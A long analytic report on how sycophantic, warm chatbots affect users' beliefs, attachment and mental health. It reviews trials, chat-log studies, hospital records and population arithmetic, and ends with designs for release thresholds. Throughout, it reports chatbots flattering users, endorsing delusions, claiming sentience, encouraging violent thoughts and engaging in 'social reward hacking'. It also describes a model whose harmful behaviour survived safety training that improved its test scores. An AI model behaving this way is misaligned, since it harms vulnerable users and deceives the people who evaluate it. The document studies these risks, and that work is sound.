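In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford (2026) first compared how 11 models and human advisers responded to people describing what they had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the person's actions 49% more often than the humans did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

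The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each had an eight-turn conversation with GPT-4o about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the model, one instructed to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified.

People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model 8–9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

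In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. The effects were larger, and people's sense of being right rose by 1.5 to 2 points. A warm, human-like tone did not change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants who thought a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought an AI had, but it didn't sway them more. Agreement can therefore affect people who have no relationship with its source, and how much they trust the source is a poor measure of how much it influences them.

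The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral version. The researchers tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The reported percentages imply that people in the live conversations rated themselves, on average, about 4.2 for being in the right after disapproval and 5.2 after agreement. Some of that gap may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves, but the experiment can't show how much.

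Most of the outcomes were intentions that people reported straight after the exchange. The best evidence of a change in behaviour comes from messages that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. In these messages, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Nobody followed up to see whether real relationships suffered.

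Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, because the effect held across age, gender and personality. Dohnány and colleagues think people with psychosis, insecure attachment or few social contacts are at greater risk. Both can be true, since sycophancy could affect most people a little and a few people much more. An experiment with ordinary volunteers would be unlikely to detect those few.

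### A month of daily use

Two trials lasted long enough for people to form some attachment. In the first, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or use one of two kinds of voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

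Loneliness and time spent socialising both fell very slightly over the four weeks. Every participant used a chatbot, so a change of season or a holiday could explain either result.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But people chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or a lonely month may have led them to talk more.

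The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence of cause, but the effects were small. For the same amount of use, people with a voice chatbot scored about 0.1 points lower for dependence on a five-point scale than people who typed. Voice also led people to talk for longer, so adjusting for time removes part of its effect. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything, so intimate conversation doesn't always increase dependence.

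Participants used the chatbot far less than people in the known cases did. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the trial. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, or about 13 hours in total. In one of those known cases, Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks.

The second trial changed how the chatbot behaved. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. They identified a pattern in its internal activity associated with seeking a relationship, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or sharing confidences. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions, from very cold (−1) to very warm (+1). They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version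 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

Attachment peaked at about +0.5 on the warmth scale, and people liked the warmest version less. The typical model released in 2025 scored about +0.3 on the same scale, so ordinary assistants may already be close to the level that produces the most attachment. A test that compared only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed the peak.

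People found the warm versions less appealing over time but grew more attached to them. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Sadness when the conversations ended was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. It rose over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

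For 23% of participants, this sadness grew even as they liked the chatbot less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. They express the added risk from warmth as a number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

The result was 23, so for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. For people who had a warm version and discussed emotional topics, the number was 11, or about 9 points. "Harm" is a strong word here, because it refers to a pattern of answers and not to an illness or injury.

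After four weeks, the warm versions had an estimated average effect of zero on people's emotional health, with a narrow 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed emotional topics finished 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. But those who discussed emotional topics were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that they missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed. That comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

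Letting the chatbot use past conversations had little effect on attachment, less than we would expect from the known cases, although participants noticed that it remembered them. Perhaps a few short conversations don't give a chatbot much worth remembering.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of a relationship with a chatbot but didn't vary how often the chatbot agreed, and a warm chatbot can still tell someone they are wrong. Cheng and colleagues did test agreement, but without a relationship. Neither experiment can show whether agreement has more effect when it comes from a chatbot the person is attached to, and the severe cases involve months of both agreement and a relationship.

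### Nineteen people who were harmed

The chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied contain both. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The remaining logs cover 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, from 19 participants, one of whom died by suicide.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages.

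The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases where users expressed suicidal thoughts, but discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases where users expressed violent thoughts towards others. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% and 33.3%, so an assessor should check the underlying data before relying on either.

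One clear example in logs like these is enough to show that a widely used chatbot has encouraged a user's violent thoughts. But the 19 volunteers were selected because they were harmed, so their logs can't show how common such harm is. The study also had no medical diagnoses, and only four participants gave their age or gender.

The most serious limitation is the lack of a comparison group. All 19 people formed a bond with the chatbot, which looks like an important warning sign. But people who use a chatbot just as heavily and come to no harm may form the same bond. To find out, researchers would need logs from those people too. They could then compare how common a feature is in each group with an odds ratio:

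odds ratio = (harmed users with the feature ÷ harmed users without it) ÷ (unharmed users with it ÷ unharmed users without it)

Suppose 15 of 20 harmed users had chatbots that claimed to be sentient, compared with 5 of 20 unharmed users. The odds ratio would be (15 ÷ 5) ÷ (5 ÷ 15) = 9, a strong association. If 15 of the 20 unharmed users also had such chatbots, the ratio would be 1 and the claim would be useless as a warning sign. Even a ratio of 9 wouldn't prove that these claims cause harm, because someone who is becoming ill may steer the chatbot towards them.

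### Evidence of benefit

Some chatbots help people. Heinz and colleagues ran a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot built for therapy, with American adults who had depression, anxiety or eating disorders. According to Moore and colleagues' summary, symptoms fell significantly more among people who used Therabot than among people on a waiting list.

Because the trial assigned people at random, it is much better evidence of cause than any lawsuit or chat log in this area. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing yet, so some of the improvement may come from expecting help or from having any regular activity. The comparison also can't show whether Therabot works as well as a human therapist. And a good result for a chatbot built for therapy is weak evidence about a companion app built to keep people talking.

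The best-known evidence that companion apps help people is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples and colleagues' 2024 survey of students who used Replika. Some of these students said the chatbot had reduced their suicidal thoughts. If they are right, a companion that often just agrees and sympathises may have prevented deaths.

Their accounts deserve as much weight and caution as accounts of harm. A survey of users leaves out those who died or gave up the app because it made them worse. Suicidal crises also often pass, so students who recovered may overestimate how much the chatbot helped. Grieving families may also blame it too much. Neither the survey nor the 19 logs had a comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

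People's ratings of a chatbot's replies are even weaker evidence. Moore and colleagues describe an experiment in which people struggled to tell a chatbot's replies from a therapist's and rated the chatbot's as more empathetic. But participants in the quarrel experiments also gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise.

The same features of a chatbot may both help and harm people. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who felt that the chatbot was concerned about them socialised more with others, while those who felt that it shared their emotions were more dependent on it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions of the chatbot improved people's mood more than cold ones immediately after a conversation, though this effect shrank over the month. An assessor needs to estimate the benefits and harms separately, because an average could hide severe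 harm to a few users behind a modest benefit to most.

### Why trials miss severe harm

No ethics board would let researchers give a suicidal or paranoid person a chatbot designed to agree with them. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so they looked for small changes in belief and behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the quarrel study, used relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit participants' distress. According to King, DeepMind is still working out how to ethically test discussions of deeply held personal beliefs.

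The trials therefore measure mild effects in mostly healthy people. This is a bigger problem than it may seem, because a rare disaster hardly changes an average. Suppose a chatbot made one user in 1,000 severely ill, lowering that person's emotional health by 3 standard deviations, and had no effect on anyone else. The average would fall by:

3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.003 standard deviations

The confidence interval in the trial by Kirk and colleagues extended to 0.05 in either direction, more than 16 times as far, so their finding of no average damage is compatible with severe harm on this scale.

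Counting severe cases directly would not help much either. A trial of 2,000 people would contain about two such cases, which could easily be due to chance. If it contained none, the rate could still be as high as about one person in 670, using the rule of thumb that the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of participants. The rate among real users could be higher still if the people most at risk don't sign up for trials or if participants use the chatbot for only a few minutes a day.

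Researchers can study people much more like those in the known severe cases without making anyone's situation worse. For example, they could recruit people who already use a companion chatbot heavily, randomly give half of them a less agreeable version, and see whether that half does better. They would have to step in if someone was in danger, which would hide some of the worst outcomes. None of the studies described here ran a trial like this.

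### Measures of relational influence

In the meantime, an assessor can watch for signs that a chatbot is gaining influence over a user before serious harm occurs. Existing studies suggest five measures.

| Measure | How to record it | What the studies found | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | Usage records, including late at night | Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent (Fang and colleagues) | Lonely people may simply talk more |
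| Disclosure | Ask what the user has told the chatbot and nobody else | Comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 (Kirk and colleagues) | It was high even with cold versions |
| Displacement of other people | Contact with friends and family, measured repeatedly | Heavier users socialised less (Fang and colleagues) | Isolation may come first |
| Deference | Whether the user follows advice more readily because it comes from this chatbot | Not measured directly | Needs an experiment |
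| Distress on losing it | Sadness when conversations end or access stops | 44% chose to say goodbye at the end of the study (Kirk and colleagues) | Some people are just being polite |

Users describe similar problems themselves. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) used language models to sort posts from two Reddit forums about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction. It found 176 posts mainly about addiction, dependency or chatbots displacing relationships, and 153 about relapse, recovery and support. People who join such forums are already worried, so the counts don't show how common these problems are. But the posts about relapse suggest that an assessor should also ask whether a user has tried to stop and failed.

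The goodbye test shows why a single measure can mislead. It measured behavior rather than questionnaire answers, since saying goodbye took extra time, and people who did it also reported much more sadness at the end of conversations. But people often said goodbye to the coldest version too, and overall the goodbye rate did not differ significantly between warm and cold versions. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one conversation, which suggests that attachment plays some part.

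Deference is the measure closest to the definition of relational influence, and the hardest to get. Hours, disclosure and distress can show that someone is attached to a chatbot, but not that the attachment changes what they believe. An experiment could separate the two. After a month of use, researchers would ask people a low-stakes question, such as which of two food supplements they prefer. Half would then get advice from the chatbot they know, and half would get exactly the same words from a chatbot they had never used:

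relational influence = average change of view with the familiar chatbot − average change with the unfamiliar one

Because the words are identical, any difference must come from the relationship, not from better arguments or more information. A difference near zero would suggest that agreement from a trusted companion is no more dangerous than the same agreement from a stranger. A large difference would mean that one-off persuasion tests, like those OpenAI ran on GPT-4o, underestimate how much a chatbot can affect someone who talks to it every night.

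## Estimate how many people are harmed

The experiments show that agreement can shift ordinary people's views a little, and the incidents show that a few users came to terrible harm. To estimate a total, an assessor has to multiply three numbers:

added harms per year = users × vulnerable share × added chance of harm

The added chance is a vulnerable user's yearly chance of severe harm with the chatbot, minus the chance the same person would have had without it. Suppose an app has 10 million users, 1% of them are vulnerable, and the added chance is 1 in 10,000. These invented inputs give 10 million × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 10 added cases a year.

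Companies know the first number and have published rough evidence on the second. Nobody has measured the third. Errors multiply, so if each number could be three times too high, the estimate could be 27 times too high.

### Users who show signs of distress

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the percentage of users who show signs of three problems in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

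| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the rates haven't changed since October 2025, which is doubtful. OpenAI has replaced its models since then and gained hundreds of millions of users, who may differ from the earlier ones. It also warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved. Adding the rows together would double-count people who show more than one sign.

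False alarms could make up much of each figure. OpenAI accepts some to catch enough real cases. It hasn't published its error rates, so the inputs to this example are invented. Suppose that 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis, and that the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 other users. It would flag 0.04% + 0.03% = 0.07% of users, the same as the published figure, and more than two in five of those flags would be false alarms.

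It is also unclear how many people the weekly figures represent over a year. If the same 1.8 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.8 million. If they were different people every week, it would be about 94 million.

Most importantly, a sign in a chat doesn't show that the chat caused harm. Someone who tells ChatGPT that he plans to die may have felt that way for years and opened the app for that reason. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a full year and a high-risk age group, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15%. But with suicidal thoughts this common, any popular chatbot would receive such messages, even if it had no effect on anybody.

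The figures also leave out how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines, but it doesn't give the share that still fell short in ordinary use. On its hardest suicide-related conversations, 9% of the updated model's replies failed. OpenAI chose those conversations to make the model fail, so the 9% rate shouldn't be applied to the 1.8 million people.

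### Conversations that could distort beliefs

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured what the chatbot did as well as how the user seemed. It covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort users' beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values.

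The most common severe type was reality distortion, which includes confirming a delusion or giving the user invented information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

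These conversations could have distorted someone's beliefs, but many may not have. The researchers found signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations. They looked for it in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 doesn't give the share of severe cases that did real damage.

The 0.048% figure probably underestimates how often beliefs are distorted, since many people who act on bad advice never come back to mention it. But it greatly overestimates how often people are severely harmed. A user who wrongly decides that her brother is a narcissist has a distorted belief, though she may not be seriously harmed.

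The ratings are also less precise than the decimals make them look. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels. If a person rated a conversation moderate and Claude rated it severe, that would still count as agreement, so the number of severe cases could be far from the true number.

The differences between topics are probably more useful to an assessor than the average. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. A companion app running on the same model could therefore have a much higher rate, because its users talk mostly about their lives.

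Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that counted complaints would miss many of these conversations.

The similarity between OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% is a coincidence. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness in a week, while Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot might mislead someone.

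### Cases that doctors and friends noticed

Another approach starts with people who became ill. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched psychiatric notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for mentions of AI. It found 28 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis, or 0.013% of the 215,712 who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026.

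The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and to bring on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen patients were having their first psychotic episode, but 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, so few were new to mental illness.

Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's 0.01% is an estimate of the share of messages that show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues write that the two figures converge, but there is no reason to expect them to match. The hospital figure also can't be turned into a risk per user, because nobody recorded how many of the 215,712 patients used chatbots, and doctors write about chatbot use only if it comes up.

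Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search of psychiatric records in one region of Denmark, which found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness. Records of such cases became more common over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that he was seeing only a small part of the problem, but that some of the increase probably came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

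A blog has produced one of the few estimates for the general population. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, 4,156 readers answered a survey without knowing its subject in advance. The survey asked whether they, their relatives, their co-workers or their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. The post assumes that each reader knew 150 such people:

77 cases ÷ (4,156 × 150) ≈ 1 in 8,000

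The author rounded this to a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000. To check the method, he also asked how many people close to the readers were identical twins or were named Michael, and the answers roughly matched the known rates.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a case. Of the 60 reports that were clear enough to use and seemed to fit, 19 concerned people who were already psychotic, and 19 concerned people with other major risk factors. Another 16 described people who had only become somewhat eccentric. The remaining six described people with no known risk factor who became fully psychotic. Counting only those six gives a rate of about 1 in 100,000 a year.

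Applied to 1.2 billion users, the two rates would mean 120,000 cases a year by the loose definition and 12,000 by the strict one. Neither figure estimates the harm chatbots cause. The loose figure includes people who would have been ill anyway. The strict figure rests on six reports from friends and leaves out everybody with a risk factor, who may be the people a chatbot harms most. The survey is useful for showing the rough size of the problem, but it is not precise enough to distinguish 5,000 cases from 50,000.

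### Fifty deaths among 1.2 billion users

California's SB 53 and OpenAI's newer framework both draw a line for severe harm at more than 50 deaths in a single incident. Suppose that a chatbot's agreement instead caused 50 deaths over a year, scattered among 1.2 billion users:

1.2 billion ÷ 50 = 24 million users per added death

Even if all 50 people came from the 1.8 million who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and those 1.8 million were the same people all year, the added risk for each would be only 1 in 36,000, which is too small for a trial of a few thousand people to detect.

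National statistics wouldn't reveal it either. The latest global estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) are for 2021. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the rate as 8.9 suicides per 100,000 people, adjusted for age. At about 9 per 100,000, a group of 1.2 billion would have this many suicides a year without any chatbot:

1.2 billion × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000

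Fifty more deaths would raise the yearly total by 0.046%. Chance alone would move that total by about 330 (√108,000) in either direction. Real changes in the rate are larger still. Between 2019 and 2021, the global rate fell from 9.0 to 8.9, and a fall that small would mean 1,200 fewer deaths in a group of this size, 24 times the number the chatbot added.

The 108,000 figure is rough because ChatGPT's users aren't a cross-section of the world. According to UN News (2025), regional suicide rates range from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, which would give between 48,000 and 138,000 deaths. Young children rarely use ChatGPT and very rarely die by suicide, so the true figure for users may be higher than the global average suggests. With any of these figures, 50 extra deaths would still be too few to detect in the total.

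An effect too small to notice in any one user can therefore add up to the number of deaths that the laws treat as a catastrophe. Suicide attempts would add to the harm. WHO says there may be more than 20 attempts for every adult who dies by suicide, so 50 deaths might go with more than 1,000 attempts.

The same arithmetic shows why lists of victims can mislead. If 108,000 users would die by suicide in a year anyway, about 2,000 would die every week. Many of them will have used a chatbot shortly before they died, and some will have told it how they felt. We would therefore expect to be able to list 25 such deaths, or 250, even if chatbots had no effect. Masley (2025), in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, raises a similar objection to reports of delusions, arguing that the stories look different when compared with the numbers.

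The objection is right about lists, but it doesn't show that chatbots are safe. Fifty added deaths would be invisible, and even 500 would be hard to see, so the lack of a visible rise is no evidence against an effect of that size. The objection also doesn't apply to everything in a chat log. If a chatbot told someone that his decision to die made sense, that is evidence about the chatbot's part in his death, which a base rate of expected deaths can't show.

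Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT wouldn't solve the problem. *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise* (Stokel-Walker, 2025) reports that the share of people aged 16 to 64 in the UK with a common mental health concern rose from 15.5% in 1993 to 22.6% in 2024. ChatGPT existed for only the last two of those 31 years. Anyone who blamed chatbots for the latest part of the rise would have to show that it wouldn't have continued without them.

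### Lives that chatbots may have saved

The estimate so far counts only deaths added. But some students who used Replika said that it had reduced their suicidal thoughts, so the full sum is:

net effect = deaths caused − deaths prevented

Suppose that over a year a chatbot's replies lead to the death of 1 in 20,000 of the same 1.8 million people and prevent the death of 1 in 10,000. Both rates are invented. The chatbot would cause 90 deaths and prevent 180, saving a net 90 lives. If the rates were swapped, the result would be a net loss of 90 lives. No available evidence rules out either result.

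Besides the 38 patients with apparent harm, the researchers found 32 in the Danish records who seemed to use chatbots in ways that could help them, such as for company or to learn about their illness. The difference between these counts doesn't measure net harm, because doctors have more reason to write down a problem than a pleasant conversation, and the notes don't show how much anyone gained or lost.

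The net effect matters to a regulator deciding whether to switch a chatbot off, because that would end the benefits too. A developer deciding how the chatbot should reply needs separate figures for deaths caused and lives saved. If the developer could prevent the 90 deaths without losing the 180 lives saved, the net saving would not justify leaving the chatbot unchanged.

### The same number of deaths from two products

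A small companion app and a huge general assistant could cause the same number of deaths in different ways. For the assistant, the table uses OpenAI's figures for the number of users and the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning. The added chances of death and all the companion app's inputs are invented.

| | Companion app | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500,000 | 1.2 billion |
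| Vulnerable share | 10% | 0.15% |
| Added yearly chance of death for a vulnerable user | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 36,000 |
| **Added deaths per year** | **50** | **50** |
| Added risk averaged over all users | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 24 million |
| Suicides expected without the product | 225 | 108,000 |
| Rise caused by the product | 22% | 0.05% |

The average user of the companion app faces 2,400 times the added risk. The app's harm would also be much easier to detect, because random variation in a yearly total of 225 would be only about 15.

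But this works only if the app's users are compared with people who have a similar underlying risk of suicide. The expected number of deaths is 225 only if the app attracts lonely and depressed people whose suicide rate is already five times the global average. A researcher who compared the app's users with the general public would expect 45 deaths, find 275, and blame the app for 230 of them instead of 50.

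A general assistant can also have a group of users much like those of a companion app. OpenAI said in October 2026 that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average gives almost no information about these heavy users. If ChatGPT had 50 million teenage users, an invented number, 2% would be a million people, twice as many as use the companion app in the table.

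### What would settle the numbers

Case reports can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse, as the review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes. A case-control study would be the quickest improvement, because researchers wouldn't need to follow millions of people and wait for a rare illness. They would find people who had recently had a first psychotic episode, match each one with someone of the same age, sex and psychiatric history who had not, and compare how both groups had used chatbots. They would need to look only at the time before the first symptoms. Comparing users with non-users would reveal little when nearly everybody uses chatbots, so they would also need to measure something narrower than use, such as months of replies that endorsed a false belief.

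Linking chat logs to health records, with patients' consent, would show whether the chatbot's agreement came before or after the symptoms. Bergson and colleagues ask for studies that follow patients forward in time and include their logs. Researchers would have to follow a whole population to learn how often new cases occur, as Shah and Morrin (2026) recommend in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* after treating a single case.

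Outside researchers have few logs to work with. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 stories of delusional spirals. People chose to send these in, so nobody can tell from them how many similar conversations ended well. The chatbot companies also have the conversations that ended well, so an independent team with access to a random sample of their logs could estimate how often a worrying exchange leads to no harm.

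OpenAI could fill some of the gaps without disclosing private messages. It could publish how many different people its system flags in a year, how often the system is wrong, and how many flagged people got a reply that endorsed their delusion or plan. Mills Rodrigo quotes Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who supported a new chatbot law in Washington State, as wishing for more data from the large companies to better inform decisions.

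Companies could also use their own updates to estimate harm. Suppose a company randomly assigned 200 million users to two equal groups, gave one group a less agreeable version for a year, and could link both groups to death records. It would expect about 9,000 suicides in each group, and a difference of roughly 270, or 3%, would be large enough to distinguish from chance. An effect of 50 deaths per 1.2 billion users would be only about four deaths in each group, so the experiment would miss it. First admissions for psychosis might be a better outcome to count, if agreement affects them more strongly than suicide.

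## Weigh relational influence against capability and set the gate

Measuring how many people chatbots harm would take years, but developers release new models every few weeks. An assessor therefore has to choose a rule while the estimates could still be wrong by a factor of ten or more. There are four main options. A developer could add a manipulation level to its capability thresholds, or limit how often a model may show harmful behaviour. Regulators could attach conditions to features such as memory, personas and access by children, or leave the harm to product-safety and consumer law, which mostly applies after someone is harmed.

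### A manipulation level

Adding a manipulation level would be the smallest change, since Google's framework already has one. The developer tests whether a model can substantially change what people believe or do, and adds safeguards if it can. These tests could catch a model far more persuasive than earlier ones, even if nobody had misused it yet. But they are slow and expensive. Google DeepMind's manipulation studies needed more than 10,000 participants, and no developer could repeat them for every update.

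The level would also miss most of the incidents. Stein-Erik Soelberg already suspected his mother, and the Chai bot would probably have changed few minds in an experiment. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) notes that research on political persuasion typically tests a single exchange, so it may underestimate influence in a long relationship. Comparing how people respond to the same advice from a familiar and an unfamiliar chatbot would measure relational influence directly. But the test needs a month of use, which would delay every release, and people in crisis couldn't ethically take part.

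In *Making AI Safe for Mental Health Use*, Brenner, a mental health clinician, proposes AI Safety Levels for Mental Health (ASL-MH). These adapt Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which tie safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are.

| Level | Kind of system | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General-purpose AI with no mental health function | Basic ethics guidelines, no mental health restrictions |
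| 2 | Apps that provide educational content | Disclaimers and expert review, no personalised advice |
| 3 | Therapy apps that offer supportive conversation | Human oversight, no use with the most severely ill |
| 4 | Tools that help clinicians assess patients | Licensed professionals only, clinical validation |
| 5 | AI that gives personalised therapeutic guidance | Shared care with mandatory human oversight |
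| 6 | Experimental systems with unknown capabilities | Research settings only, international oversight |

These levels might have prevented the problem with Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot. Once Tessa used generative AI, it gave personal advice, which would have moved it above level 2 and required human oversight.

But GPT-4o and the Chai bot could both have stayed at level 1, because their makers didn't sell them as mental health products. Brenner cites a survey in which 48.7% of 499 Americans had used a language model for psychological support in the previous year, so a system's official purpose is a poor guide to how people use it. An earlier framework, *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare*, has a similar limit because its levels of autonomy are for AI that provides mental health support. The levels would be more useful if an assessor assigned them by observed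 use. Brenner calls the scheme preliminary and wants an expert panel to develop it.

### A limit on measured behaviour

Under the second design, the developer runs long test conversations and measures how often the model does specific things, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging a user from seeking help. If pⱼ is the rate of behaviour j and Lⱼ is the limit for it, the rule is:

release if, for every behaviour j, pⱼ < Lⱼ

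This applies to models of any ability and can distinguish between those that a capability threshold treats alike. In the replayed conversations of *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o endorsed delusions in 36.7% of the relevant replies and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. Almost any limit an assessor might choose would fall between these two rates.

Choosing the limit is harder than it looks, because a low rate per reply can still mean frequent harm for a heavy user. Suppose a model endorses a delusion 1% of the time when it has the opportunity, and a user gives it 200 opportunities in a day. If the replies were independent, the chance of at least one endorsement that day would be:

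1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Real replies aren't independent, because a chatbot that has endorsed a belief tends to keep endorsing it. Some users would get no endorsements and others dozens. A limit on the share of long conversations that go wrong would therefore be more informative than a limit per reply.

A stricter limit requires more test conversations. A developer that wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of conversations fail needs about 300 conversations with no failures, and a limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000. Software can run that many, but an automated judge would have to score them. If the judge detects only 60% of failures and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of about 1.7%.

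The main danger is that developers will train their models to pass the test. Williams and colleagues gave safety training to a model that had learned to encourage harm in gullible users, and found that its test scores could improve while the behaviour remained. Training to pass would be harder if outside testers used unpublished conversations. But the limit covers only what the chatbot writes, not what happens to the user, so even a chatbot that passes because it never endorses a delusion can still keep someone up all night.

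OpenAI's baseline tests for emotional reliance are a step towards this design, but they don't appear to have a published pass mark.

### The case for socioaffective alignment

Much of the research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, assumes that what a person wants is fixed and independent of the system. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue that this assumption fails once someone has a relationship with an AI, because the relationship can change what the person wants and how they judge the AI's replies. They propose socioaffective alignment, which evaluates a system together with its influence on the user's mind and relationships over time.

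"Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment" calls the main failure "social reward hacking". A system does this when it uses social cues to shape a user's preferences or perceptions in ways that bring it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term well-being. Examples include sycophancy and discouraging someone from deleting an app. Neither the developer nor the system has to intend it. The description fits the GPT-4o update of April 2025 well, and social reward hacking is a plausible risk of Chai's filter, which treated a user's decision to keep writing as success.

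The paper describes three conflicts that such a system can create within one person. The user's immediate comfort may conflict with their long-term growth, for example when they would benefit from hearing that they are wrong. A choice may feel like the user's own although the relationship has shaped it. A companion that relieves loneliness may make human company seem like too much trouble.

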